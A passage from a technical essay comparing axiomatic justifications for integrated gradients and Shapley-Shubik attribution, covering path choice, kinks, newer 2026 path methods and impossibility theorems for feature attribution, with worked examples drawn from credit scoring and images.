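| single monotone paths | symmetry, affine scale invariance | being a single path |
| all methods | linearity, efficiency, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | proportionality |
| all methods | efficiency, dummy, linearity, symmetric monotonicity | symmetric monotonicity |
| all methods | linearity, exponent rule, continuity under Taylor approximation | exponent rule |

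The first three theorems cover analytic functions and networks that combine analytic layers with ReLUs. Together, these include most standard feed-forward networks. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series in some region around each point, as polynomials, exponentials and the sigmoid function do. For networks with ReLUs, these theorems apply only where integrated gradients is defined. The fourth theorem covers only analytic functions.

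### One path shape for every input

The first theorem considers only methods that follow a single monotone path for each baseline and input. For any applicant, we can measure each feature on a scale where the baseline value is 0 and the applicant's value is 1. On these scales, the path for every applicant who differs from the baseline in all three features runs from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Affine scale invariance requires all these applicants to have the same rescaled path. If one applicant's path has income halfway to its final value when savings are a quarter of the way, the others' paths must too.

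Symmetry did not apply to the lender's features before, because no two of them had equal values. On the new scale they all run from 0 to 1, so symmetry applies to every pair. It then forces the features to move together, by an argument like the one Lerma and Lucas used for smooth paths.

For example, suppose the path follows the S-shaped curve x₂ = 3x₁² − 2x₁³, where x₂ lags behind until both features reach 1/2 and is ahead after that. The product x₁x₂ still gives each feature 1/2. But if we cap the product at 1/4, the function stops changing when the features meet, and only the first half of the path counts. On that half, x₁ gets

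∫₀^½ (3x₁² − 2x₁³) dx₁ = 3/32,

and x₂ gets the remaining 5/32. The capped product treats the two features alike, so symmetry requires 1/8 each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's proof uses such capped products, which a network with ReLUs can compute, to rule out any path on which two features differ. The path must therefore be straight on the new scale, and it stays straight when we return to dollars and years.

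The paper also considers replacing scale invariance with a stronger symmetry axiom. This axiom covers features with different values and requires that swapping the values of two interchangeable features also swaps their attributions. It doesn't single out the straight line either, because the serial path moves all features by the same rule and therefore satisfies it too.

Neither axiom in this theorem rules out averaging over paths. Shapley-Shubik satisfies both, and so does any weighted average of it with Aumann-Shapley, so for x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) the axioms allow x₁ any share from 1/2 to 2/3. The theorem gives 2/3 only because it assumes that the method does not average over paths.

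Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this assumption by computing time, since a single path is the fastest kind of average to compute. That practical reason doesn't make other methods' attributions wrong. It is also weak when the time saved is small. With two features, averaging a curve with its mirror image takes only about twice as long as following one path, yet the assumption excludes that average along with Shapley-Shubik's average over n! paths. Shapley's value is itself an average over orders, so someone who came to attribution from game theory would have little reason to accept the restriction.

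*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) assumes even more, taking one smooth path as given. It proves that its axioms then force the usual integral of slopes along that path, but acknowledges that this leaves open which path to use.

### Proportionality

The second theorem covers all methods, whether or not they use paths. It relies on Friedman and Moulin's result for cost functions, which applies because non-decreasing positivity rules out negative cost shares. The same steps as in the theorem on averages of paths then extend the result to functions that can decrease and to ReLU networks.

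Dummy is missing from the list because the other axioms imply it. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, scale invariance and proportionality give attributions of 2 and 1 for 2x₁ + x₂, and 1 and 1 for x₁ + x₂. By linearity, subtracting the second pair from the first gives the attributions for the function x₁, which are 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, on which the function does not depend. The same argument works for higher powers with longer sums.

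Proportionality is the axiom that singles out integrated gradients here. By itself it applies only to functions of the unweighted sum of the inputs, but with affine scale invariance it applies to functions of any weighted sum, including logistic regression. Suppose a lender's model predicts the probability that an applicant will repay. The applicant's income adds 3 to the log-odds and savings add 1, raising the log-odds from −2 to 2 and the probability from 0.12 to 0.88.

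| Method | Income | Savings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | 0.571 | 0.190 | 3.0 |
| Shapley-Shubik | 0.612 | 0.150 | 4.1 |

An analyst who already reads this model as "3 from income, 1 from savings" has a good reason to want the probability divided in the same ratio, and that reason does not depend on using a straight-line path.

Proportionality is less attractive when the score has a steep threshold. Suppose the score depends on the same kind of sum, which rises from 0 to 4, but almost all of the increase in the score happens as the sum passes 2. Income adds 3 points to the sum, which is enough to pass the threshold on its own, while savings add only 1, which isn't. Moving savings from the baseline value to the applicant's value therefore barely changes the score, whether or not income has moved. Proportionality still gives savings a quarter of the credit, while Shapley-Shubik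 gives them almost none. Someone who wants attributions to reflect the effect of replacing whole values would reject the axiom.

The authors illustrate proportionality with investors whose joint return depends only on the total dollars invested, where paying each investor in proportion to their investment seems fair. They note that the principle doesn't always suit investors who contribute different kinds of things, and concede that at first glance it seems more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning.

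### Symmetric monotonicity

The third theorem adapts an idea about incentives inside firms. When a firm divides shared costs among its products, the rule it uses can tempt product managers to change the production process to their own advantage. In *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) therefore wanted a rule that rewards efficiency by giving a product a lower unit cost if its marginal cost falls at every level of output. Young proved, without assuming additivity, that Aumann-Shapley is the only "symmetric" method that does this.

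The question mattered in practice. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) proposed using Aumann-Shapley prices to divide transport costs among units of cargo with different destinations. They credit Billera, Heath and Raanan with first using such prices, for telephone bills at Cornell University.

*The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), a survey, traces the idea to Young's derivation of the Shapley value without additivity. An early version of that derivation, in Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), requires that a player's share not fall if the player adds at least as much to every group as before.

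Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the continuous version for models. A feature's per-unit attribution is its attribution divided by the distance it moves from baseline to input. If income gets 200 points for a rise of 30,000 dollars, its per-unit attribution is 1/150 of a point per dollar. Symmetric monotonicity has two parts:

- If the slope of f in feature i is nowhere greater than the slope of g in feature j, then the per-unit attribution of i in f is not greater than that of j in g.
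- A feature whose input equals its baseline gets zero.

The functions f and g can be the same or different, and so can the features i and j. The second part extends the first to features that don't move. If the slope always lies between −10 and 10, a feature that moves by 0.01 must get an attribution between −0.1 and 0.1, and this range shrinks to zero as the distance does.

The axiom implies proportionality. If f depends only on the sum of the features, its slope is the same in every feature at every point. The axiom then applies in both directions between any two features, so all features that differ from their baseline values have the same attribution per unit of change. With a zero baseline, attributions are therefore proportional to input values.

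Shapley-Shubik fails this test on (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where it gives 34 per unit to x₁ and 46 per unit to x₂. It passes if we only compare a feature with itself in two models. So does every other average of monotone paths, because such an average adds up the feature's slopes with weights that all have the same sign. The comparison between different features is therefore needed to single out Aumann-Shapley. Young's argument about incentives supports only the same-feature comparison, because it concerns a single product whose marginal cost falls.

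### Why comparing slopes fixes the shares

The function x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline shows how the proof works. Its slope in x₂ is x₁², which is also the slope of x₁³/3 in x₁. By symmetric monotonicity, x₂ gets the same amount from x₁²x₂ as x₁ gets from x₁³/3. That amount is 1/3, because the dummy and efficiency axioms give x₁ all of x₁³/3. By efficiency, x₁ gets the remaining 2/3 of x₁²x₂.

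For longer products, the proof repeats this step, replacing a factor of one feature with a factor of another until only one feature is left. It then extends the result from polynomials to other analytic functions. For any slope ∂ᵢf, there are polynomials slightly above and below it everywhere in the box. By symmetric monotonicity, the attribution for f lies between the attributions for functions whose slopes in feature i are these polynomials, and the gap can be as small as we like.

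The theorem lists linearity as an axiom, but for analytic functions the other axioms already imply it. To see this for polynomials, let p be the slope of f in x₁. The attribution of x₁ depends only on p, so we can replace f with F, the integral of p over x₁. The slopes of F in the other features have lower degree in those features than p does. Symmetric monotonicity lets us treat each of these slopes as the slope in x₁ of some new function, and repeat. After finitely many rounds, the remaining functions depend only on x₁, and dummy and efficiency fix their attributions. We then work back through the rounds, using efficiency to fix all the other attributions.

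This matters because linearity is the most disputed of Shapley's axioms. Young likewise noted that, for set functions, one can "deduce linearity" from the condition on marginal contributions together with efficiency and symmetry.

ReLU networks need stronger axioms because they don't have slopes everywhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn solve this either by adding non-decreasing positivity or by comparing the effects of small steps instead of slopes. In the second approach, a small enough step in feature i must, at every point, change f by no more per unit than a step of the same size in feature j changes g. This approach implies non-decreasing positivity, as we can see by comparing a function that never falls with one that is zero everywhere.

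### Would a neutral reader accept it?

The choice of units makes no difference when we compare points per dollar with points per year. If we count income in thousands of dollars, its slope and its per-unit attribution both become 1,000 times larger. By linearity, this is the same as multiplying the model by 1,000, which the axiom already covers.

We can use the same fact to state the axiom without units. We measure each feature's effect by how much f changes when the feature moves another 1% of the way from baseline to input. If the effect of income is at least k times that of savings at every point in the box, income must get at least k times the credit.

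For k = 1, this is hard to dispute, and Shapley-Shubik satisfies it too. If income's effect is at least as large as that of savings everywhere, then replacing savings with income in any group can't lower v, so income's Shapley value is at least as large. The two methods differ only for other values of k. In the cube, the effect of x₁ is five times that of x₂ at every point, but Shapley-Shubik gives x₁ 170/46, or about 3.7, times as much credit. One can accept that a larger effect deserves more credit without accepting that credit must be proportional to effect.

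In credit scoring, Chen requires that more serious late payments count for at least as much as less serious ones. If the more serious kind has the steeper slope everywhere, this requirement is symmetric monotonicity applied to two features of one model. Chen's argument for it concerns borrowers and regulators, not paths, so it is an independent reason to accept the axiom. Of the four sets of axioms, the one with symmetric monotonicity probably gives a neutral reader the best reason to choose integrated gradients, at least when the features are of similar kinds.

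### The exponent rule and Taylor series

The fourth theorem begins with the rule that each feature in a product of powers gets credit in proportion to its exponent. By linearity, this rule determines the attributions for every polynomial. The continuity axiom then determines them for other functions f, using the Taylor polynomials of f around the baseline, which are the sums of the terms in its Taylor series up to some degree. The axiom requires the attributions for these polynomials to approach the attributions for f as the degree grows.

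The theorem is false without linearity, which the paper's summary table includes but the printed theorem omits. For example, a method could use integrated gradients for functions with a single Taylor term and double the integrated-gradients attributions for all others. This method would still obey the exponent rule and the continuity axiom.

There is also a problem with the class of functions. The authors state that the Taylor polynomials of an analytic function converge to it throughout the box, but this can fail far from the baseline. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is analytic everywhere, yet its Taylor series around 0 converges only when x is between −π and π. If x moves from 0 to 4, the sigmoid rises by 0.482, and integrated gradients credits x with all of it. These are its attributions for the Taylor polynomials:

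| Degree of the polynomial | Attribution of x |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 1.80 |
| 7 | −1.65 |
| 9 | 3.94 |

They get further from 0.482 as the degree grows, so integrated gradients violates the continuity axiom here. The theorem holds if we restrict it to functions whose Taylor polynomials and their slopes converge uniformly on the box. We could instead use other polynomials that approximate the slopes everywhere in the box, as the proof of the third theorem does.

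Of these axioms, only the exponent rule excludes Shapley-Shubik. If we keep continuity and linearity but replace the exponent rule with equal shares for all the features in a product, the same argument singles out Shapley-Shubik. The exponent rule also comes close to assuming the answer, because it specifies the Aumann-Shapley attributions for every product of powers. Someone who thinks x₂ is as necessary as x₁ in x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ would have no reason to adopt it as an axiom.

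### How much the four theorems add up to

The theorems are not fully independent. Symmetric monotonicity implies proportionality, which, together with linearity and affine scale invariance, implies the exponent rule. A reader who rejects proportionality must therefore reject the second and third sets of axioms, and is unlikely to find the fourth persuasive. The first set doesn't include proportionality, but it assumes a single path.

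Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that "it is unlikely that there is a single best attribution method", citing Friedman and Moulin's proof that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. They think the less common axioms indicate the contexts where integrated gradients is preferable, and they expect properties suited to other contexts to exclude it. Demand monotonicity is one such property, since integrated gradients violates it.

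### Kinks along the whole line

Integrated gradients is undefined when the straight line runs along a kink, as it does for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), and none of these theorems provides a rule for that case.

Such ties can occur in practice. Many image networks have layers that keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. In a large enough patch of uniform colour, neighbouring values are equal, and they stay equal along the whole path from a black baseline to the image.

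One remedy is to smooth the kinks. The softplus function ln(1 + e^(αz))/α is a smooth approximation of the ReLU that gets closer as α grows. The gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals (ln 2)/α, or about 0.007 for α = 100. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace every ReLU in a network with a softplus. They prove that as α grows, the attributions for the smooth networks converge to integrated gradients for the original network, provided the straight line meets kinks only on a negligible set, such as a finite number of points.

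The proof treats each ReLU separately. Away from its kink, a ReLU has slope 0 or 1, and the slope of the softplus approaches the same value. The slopes of the smooth networks therefore converge at almost every point of the line. Because a softplus never has a slope above 1, these slopes also stay bounded, so their averages along the line converge too.

Near a kink, the convergence can be slow. At the input (1.01, 1), the line leaves the kink immediately, and integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit for the maximum. If we write the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the smooth versions give:

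| α | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.626 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.940 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 1.003 | 0.007 |
| limit | 1.010 | 0 |

The theorem doesn't apply at (1, 1), but the smooth versions still have attributions there. The softplus has slope 1/2 at zero, so each feature gets 1/2 for every value of α. These attributions depend on how the network computes the maximum. Applying a ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, so x₂ + ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) is the same function. But with two softplus functions in a row, the slope at zero is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so x₁ gets 1/3 and x₂ gets 2/3. The limit therefore violates implementation invariance on a kink.

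Economists met the same difficulty with cost functions. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, points out that a firm that always chooses the cheapest way to produce its goods typically has a cost function with kinks. Haimanko proves that exactly one method satisfies five axioms on piecewise linear cost functions. The axioms are efficiency, additivity, scale invariance, a monotonicity condition similar to non-decreasing positivity, and consistency. Consistency requires that goods that affect the cost only through their total have the same unit price as a single combined good would.

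This method is closely related to Mertens's extension of the diagonal formula, which averages slopes at random points near the line. The random step away from the line has an independent Cauchy-distributed component for each good. An average of independent, identically distributed Cauchy variables has the same distribution as each of them, so splitting a good into several identical ones doesn't change the method's prices, as consistency requires.

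A network with ReLUs and otherwise linear layers is piecewise linear. Haimanko's theorem assumes that costs never fall, but we can extend it to networks whose output can fall by again adding a steep linear function and subtracting its attributions. When the straight line runs along the border between two linear pieces, the method averages the slopes on the two sides. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), x₁ has slope 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so each feature gets 1/2, no matter how the network computes the maximum.

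## What does the straight path cost, and how much does the choice of path matter?

The straight path depends on how we record each feature. For example, if we record x₁² instead of x₁, the path changes, and the Aumann-Shapley share of x₁ in x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The Shapley-Shubik share is 1/2 either way.

### Straight on which scale?

In the old coordinates, the new line is the curve (t, t²). More generally, x₂ equals x₁ᵖ on the path (t, tᵖ), so this path is a straight line in the coordinates x₁ and x₂^(1/p). We can straighten any path on which every feature keeps moving forward by relabeling each value of a feature with the time at which the path reaches it. All the features then advance together from 0 to 1. Choosing such a path therefore amounts to choosing a scale for each feature on which it changes evenly. Integrated gradients uses the scales on which the model receives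 its inputs.

This can matter a great deal to the lender. Suppose the score jumps from 400 to 700 once income exceeds 50,000 and the applicant also has either more than 11,000 in savings or more than eight years in the job. On the straight line, savings pass their threshold halfway along, income at two thirds and job history at 78%. Income completes the requirements, so it gets all 300 points. If the bank instead records the logarithm of savings, 11,000 is 74% of the way from 2,000 to 20,000. Savings then pass their threshold after income but before job history, so savings get all 300 points. Shapley-Shubik gives income 200 points and the other two features 50 each in both cases.

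In *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020), Ward, Kamkar and Budzik count this stability as an advantage of Shapley-Shubik. The economist Yves Sprumont had studied the same property, ordinality, in *Ordinal Cost Sharing* (1998).

Among averages of monotone paths, only the random-order methods satisfy ordinality. The case of two features that run from 0 to 1 shows why. Suppose x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.3 on some fraction of the paths when x₁ passes 0.5. Rescaling x₂ can move this interval anywhere strictly between 0 and 1, and ordinality requires the fraction to stay the same. Infinitely many such intervals fit side by side, so the fraction must be zero. So x₂ is at 0 or 1 whenever x₁ moves. Rescaling x₁ shows that the fraction of paths with x₂ at 1 also stays constant as x₁ moves, which leaves only the random-order methods. Of these,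 only Shapley-Shubik satisfies symmetry.

If we give up additivity, we can use other methods. The Moulin-Shenker rule, for instance, satisfies ordinality because it raises users' payments at equal rates, and payments don't depend on how we measure the goods.

### Are steps of brightness players?

The uniqueness proof for Aumann-Shapley treats equal pieces of demand as interchangeable players. In the water plant, a piece is a litre of water, which somebody could have ordered separately, so it's reasonable that splitting an order shouldn't change the bill. This is harder to justify for an image, because nobody supplies a tenth of a pixel's brightness separately. It is harder still for a language model, which represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, because most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any word.

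Ward and colleagues argue that half a player makes no sense in a sports team, but that most inputs in machine learning are continuous, so Shapley-Shubik is just as artificial when it treats each one as an indivisible player. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't explain why equal steps should count equally.

A better reply is that the steps needn't be players as long as they are equal for the model. The first layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of its inputs, so each tenth of a pixel's brightness adds the same amount to a given sum. If one pixel has twice the weight of another in every sum, one step of the first has the same effect as two steps of the second. For pixels and embeddings, the network's input scale is therefore a natural choice.

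The reply has a drawback when a bank can choose the scale. One bank might train a network on income and another bank might train one on the logarithm of income, and the two networks might give nearly the same score to every applicant. Using each network's input scale could then give the same applicant two quite different explanations. The reply fails altogether for decision trees, because a tree only compares each feature with thresholds and never adds features together.

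### Faded images and patchworks

From a black baseline, the straight line passes through dimmed copies of the image, while the Shapley-Shubik paths pass through images in which some pixels are still black and the rest have their final values. These mixed images can be far from the line. If each of 10,000 pixels changes by one unit, the line is 100 units long, and a mixed image with half its pixels at their final values is 50 units from the nearest point on the line.

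The line also avoids some impossible cases. In the earlier example where one corner was a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job, the midpoint of the line is a 35-year-old with 13 years in it. If both endpoints satisfy a limit such as "years in the job can't exceed age minus 16", every point on the line between them does too.

However, a possible input isn't always a typical one. If the baseline is another photograph, the input halfway along the straight path looks like a double exposure.

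The straight path can also make attributions depend on irrelevant details of the model. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, moved a small bump in a function around a circle and recorded the attributions at a fixed input. The integrated gradients attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input, even though it was far from the input. Murphy and Shrestha call such effects "shadows".

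Integrated gradients can give large attributions even when the output is the same at both ends of the path. Suppose f is zero except for a narrow, bell-shaped bump of height 1 near the middle of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output is 0 at both ends, so the attributions add up to 0. If the bump's centre is one standard deviation from the line, on the side where x₂ is larger, x₁ gets −0.76 and x₂ gets 0.76. On the other side, the signs swap. A narrower bump whose centre is still one standard deviation from the line gives the same attributions, because its slopes are steeper in the same proportion.

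Shapley-Shubik gives both features 0 here because the bump misses the corners. But if we put the bump at the corner (1, 0), Shapley-Shubik gives 1/2 and −1/2, and integrated gradients gives both features 0. Odd behaviour of the model can distort either method's attributions if it occurs at the points where that method evaluates the model.

### Small changes near a kink

Integrated gradients can also jump when the input barely moves, as it does for the minimum of two features. Lundstrom and colleagues prove this with the function |x₁ − x₂| and a baseline of (0, 0). For inputs just below the diagonal, such as (1, 0.999), x₁ gets 1. Just above it, at (1, 1.001), x₁ gets −1. The attribution changes by 2 however close the two inputs are. (The printed proof has the two signs the wrong way round.)

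For smooth functions, this sensitivity has a proven upper limit. Let M be the steepest slope of f in feature i, L the most that the slopes of f can change per unit of distance, and d the width of the box in feature i. If the input moves by a small distance, the attribution of feature i changes by at most (M + dL/2) times that distance. For x₁²x₂ on the unit square, the limit is about 3.6 per unit of distance, but the attribution of x₁ never changes by more than about 1.5 per unit.

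The limit guarantees little when the function is nearly kinked. For the maximum of two features, smoothed with a softplus of sharpness α, the limit is 1 + α/4, which is 26 for α = 100 and 2,501 for α = 10,000.

Shapley-Shubik doesn't have this problem, because it uses the outputs of f instead of its slopes. If f changes by at most K per unit of distance, each attribution changes by at most 2K per unit. For |x₁ − x₂|, moving from (1, 0.999) to (1, 1.001) only changes the attribution of x₁ from 0.001 to 0.

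### An experiment on path choice

Ward and colleagues, who work at Zest AI, compare Shapley-Shubik with the firm's own method, Generalized Integrated Gradients, which follows the straight line but can handle the jumps in decision trees. On smooth stretches it adds up slopes as usual. Where the line crosses several thresholds at the same point, it uses Shapley's formula to divide the jump. For example, if all three of the lender's thresholds were halfway along the line, it would give 200, 50 and 50.

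The experiment uses an artificial problem with two features and two classes. Ward and colleagues drew 300 points around (0, 0) and 300 around (1, 1), in clouds stretched along the diagonal, and trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the class. They then explained the predictions for 20 points on the diagonal, using all 600 points as baselines. Both methods gave the two features roughly equal credit.

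Next, Ward and colleagues retrained the model with extra points spread evenly over a wider area, but kept the same baselines. With 25 extra points, Shapley-Shubik began to give x₁ more credit than x₂. With 100, it gave x₁ more than twice as much credit for some inputs, and with 200, up to six times as much. The straight-line attributions changed much less. They conclude that the straight line is more robust, because the Shapley-Shubik paths go through regions with little training data.

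The formula that generated the classes suggests another reading. It almost certainly puts a point at (1, 0) in the same class as (1, 1), and a point at (0, 1) in the same class as (0, 0), so among these four corners only a change in x₁ changes the class. If we apply both methods to the true probabilities, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Shapley-Shubik gives x₁ all the credit and the straight line gives each feature about half. As the extra points arrived, the model's predictions at (1, 0) and (0, 1) became more accurate, and the Shapley-Shubik attributions changed with them. The straight-line attributions were stable largely because they don't depend on the predictions at those two corners.

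The experiment therefore supports using the straight line when explanations should not depend on thinly sampled regions, but gives little support for using it to learn what each feature would do on its own. Ward and colleagues write that neither algorithm is better in general, though they recommend the straight line when no other path is clearly more meaningful.

Attribution methods often disagree outside artificial examples too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But those methods differ in more than their paths, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of path choice.

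### New paths from 2026

Several papers from 2026 still credit each change in the output to the inputs that are moving, but they replace the single straight line from a fixed baseline.

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* separates the two decisions. Its uniqueness theorem addresses the first, for any fixed smooth path that doesn't stop. Let hᵢ(t) = ∂ᵢf × γᵢ' be the rate at which feature i changes f along the path γ. The theorem assumes that feature i's attribution depends on f only through hᵢ, and that some model g has the same hᵢ but a rate of zero for every other feature. The dummy axiom gives those other features nothing for g, so by efficiency feature i gets the whole change in g, which is the integral of hᵢ. Because f and g have the same hᵢ, feature i must get the same amount for f.

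This argument doesn't need linearity, although the theorem lists it as an axiom. The argument relies mainly on the assumption about hᵢ, which already excludes methods that use more than one path, including Shapley-Shubik.

The paper chooses the path using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. It looks for the flow that turns a simple distribution, such as random noise, into the distribution of the data with the least total kinetic energy. To explain an image, the method follows this flow backwards from the image to a starting point in the noise. In the ideal case, every image travels in a straight line, so the method is integrated gradients with a baseline matched to each image. In practice, a network learns the flow, and its paths are only approximately straight. The matching also depends on units, because kinetic energy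 adds up squared distances, so measuring a feature in smaller units gives it more weight.

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, follows a path of distributions instead of single inputs. For images, it starts with independent random values for every pixel, then gradually shifts their averages towards the real image and reduces the noise. Each pixel's attribution is the change in the model's average output caused by the change in that pixel's distribution. Shadows become weaker because the model's output is averaged over a wide range of inputs early in the path, so a small bump has little effect on the average.

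This can give very different attributions from the straight line. For x₁²x₂, suppose the averages of both features rise evenly from 0 to 1 while their standard deviations fall evenly from 1 to 0. Then x₁ gets 1/3 and x₂ gets 2/3, the reverse of the Aumann-Shapley shares. Learning the value of x₁ matters less than its exponent suggests because the average of x₁² is 1 at the start, due to the noise, and 1 again at the end.

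Murphy and Shrestha compared their method with others on 1,000 images and two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. One test removes or restores the pixels with the largest attributions and measures the effect on the model's output. These are some scores for ResNet-50, where higher is better:

| Method | Ranking pixels by size of attribution | Ranking by positive attributions only |
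|---|---|---|
| integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| straight lines from many training images | 0.085 | 0.086 |
| SmoothGrad (average slope near the input) | 0.165 | 0.020 |

SmoothGrad scores twice as high as integrated gradients if we ignore the signs of attributions, but only about a quarter as high if we count only positive ones. Using many baselines instead of one makes little difference. Murphy and Shrestha report that Reveal-IG came first or second on all their measures for both networks, with the clearest lead on measures that use signs. In any test that removes pixels, however, the damage to the image may change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the importance of those pixels.

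*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line but draws the baseline at random from points on it. This is the same as giving more weight to slopes closer to the input. With uniform sampling, the weight at time t is t, so for x₁²x₂ the method assigns 1/2 to x₁ and 1/4 to x₂. These sum to 3/4 because the method divides up the difference between f(x) and the average of f along the line.

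They prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance of the attributions to a third if the slopes have random noise that is independent from point to point. But it also shrinks the attributions. For a linear model, every attribution falls by half, while the typical error falls only to 58% of its former size, so the noise is larger relative to the signal. Halving the ordinary attributions would cut the variance further, to a quarter. Their numerical test adds artificial noise to three small functions, so it confirms the formula but doesn't show a benefit for real networks.

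*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) passes credit back from effects to their causes. Suppose a model's output depends only on the activity of one gene, x₂, but raising the activity of another gene, x₁, by 1 raises x₂ by 0.5. For f = x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The causal method gives 0.5 to each, because x₁ accounts for half the rise in x₂. It evaluates the model at the same points on the straight line as integrated gradients and only divides the credit differently, although the paper describes this as a change of path.

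The method needs a causal graph, and researchers often have only part of one. In a simulation with known causal effects, it matched the accuracy of a causal version of the Shapley value and took minutes instead of hours. Like conditional expectations, it gives credit to features that the model ignores, so it suits questions about biology better than questions about the model.

The new methods keep different axioms:

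| Method | Efficiency | Linearity | Dummy | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transport paths | yes, from the matched starting point | yes | yes | not guaranteed |
| paths through distributions | yes, for average outputs | yes, if the noise schedule ignores the model | yes | if the distributions treat the features alike |
| baselines sampled on the line | only relative to the average output on the line | yes | yes | yes |
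| causal paths | yes | under conditions | no | under conditions |

### What no choice of path can reveal

Inferring from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would increase the output, as many people do, can be no better than guessing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that satisfies efficiency and a weak form of linearity, required only for sums of single-feature functions. All averages of path methods satisfy both, so no choice of path avoids the problem.

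Two models with one feature show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises linearly from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with slope −1, so it also equals 1 at the input. Efficiency gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, but a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

The general proof uses the same trick. We can fix any behaviour near the input, then bend the function between there and the baseline to produce any attribution. This requires a baseline some distance from the input and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as large enough ReLU networks do. Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a test in which someone who sees only the attribution must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. In the worst case, that person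 chooses correctly no more often than they would by ignoring the attribution.

The theorem covers the worst case, which trained models might avoid. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and n at least 2. They find that the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. This result needs a condition they don't state, for instance that the baselines average zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

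They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then tested attribution methods on two tasks. One was to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, within 10% of the feature's range. The other was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Methods that use only the network's behavior near the input, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

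Integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's axioms, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem shows that satisfying these axioms doesn't guarantee that an attribution describes how the model behaves near the input. An attribution divides up the difference between the model's output at the input and at a baseline, and that difference can include changes far from the input.

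Other impossibility results concern different problems. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with features that carry nearly the same information, so equally good models may rely on different ones. A ranking faithful to each model must then differ between models or leave some features unranked. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups instead. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward.

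That criticism is not quite fair, since Bilodeau and colleagues do propose an alternative, which is to change the feature and look at the output. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of change in a feature, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows quickly when features act together. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes about 20,000 trials to detect an effect more than 90% of the time.
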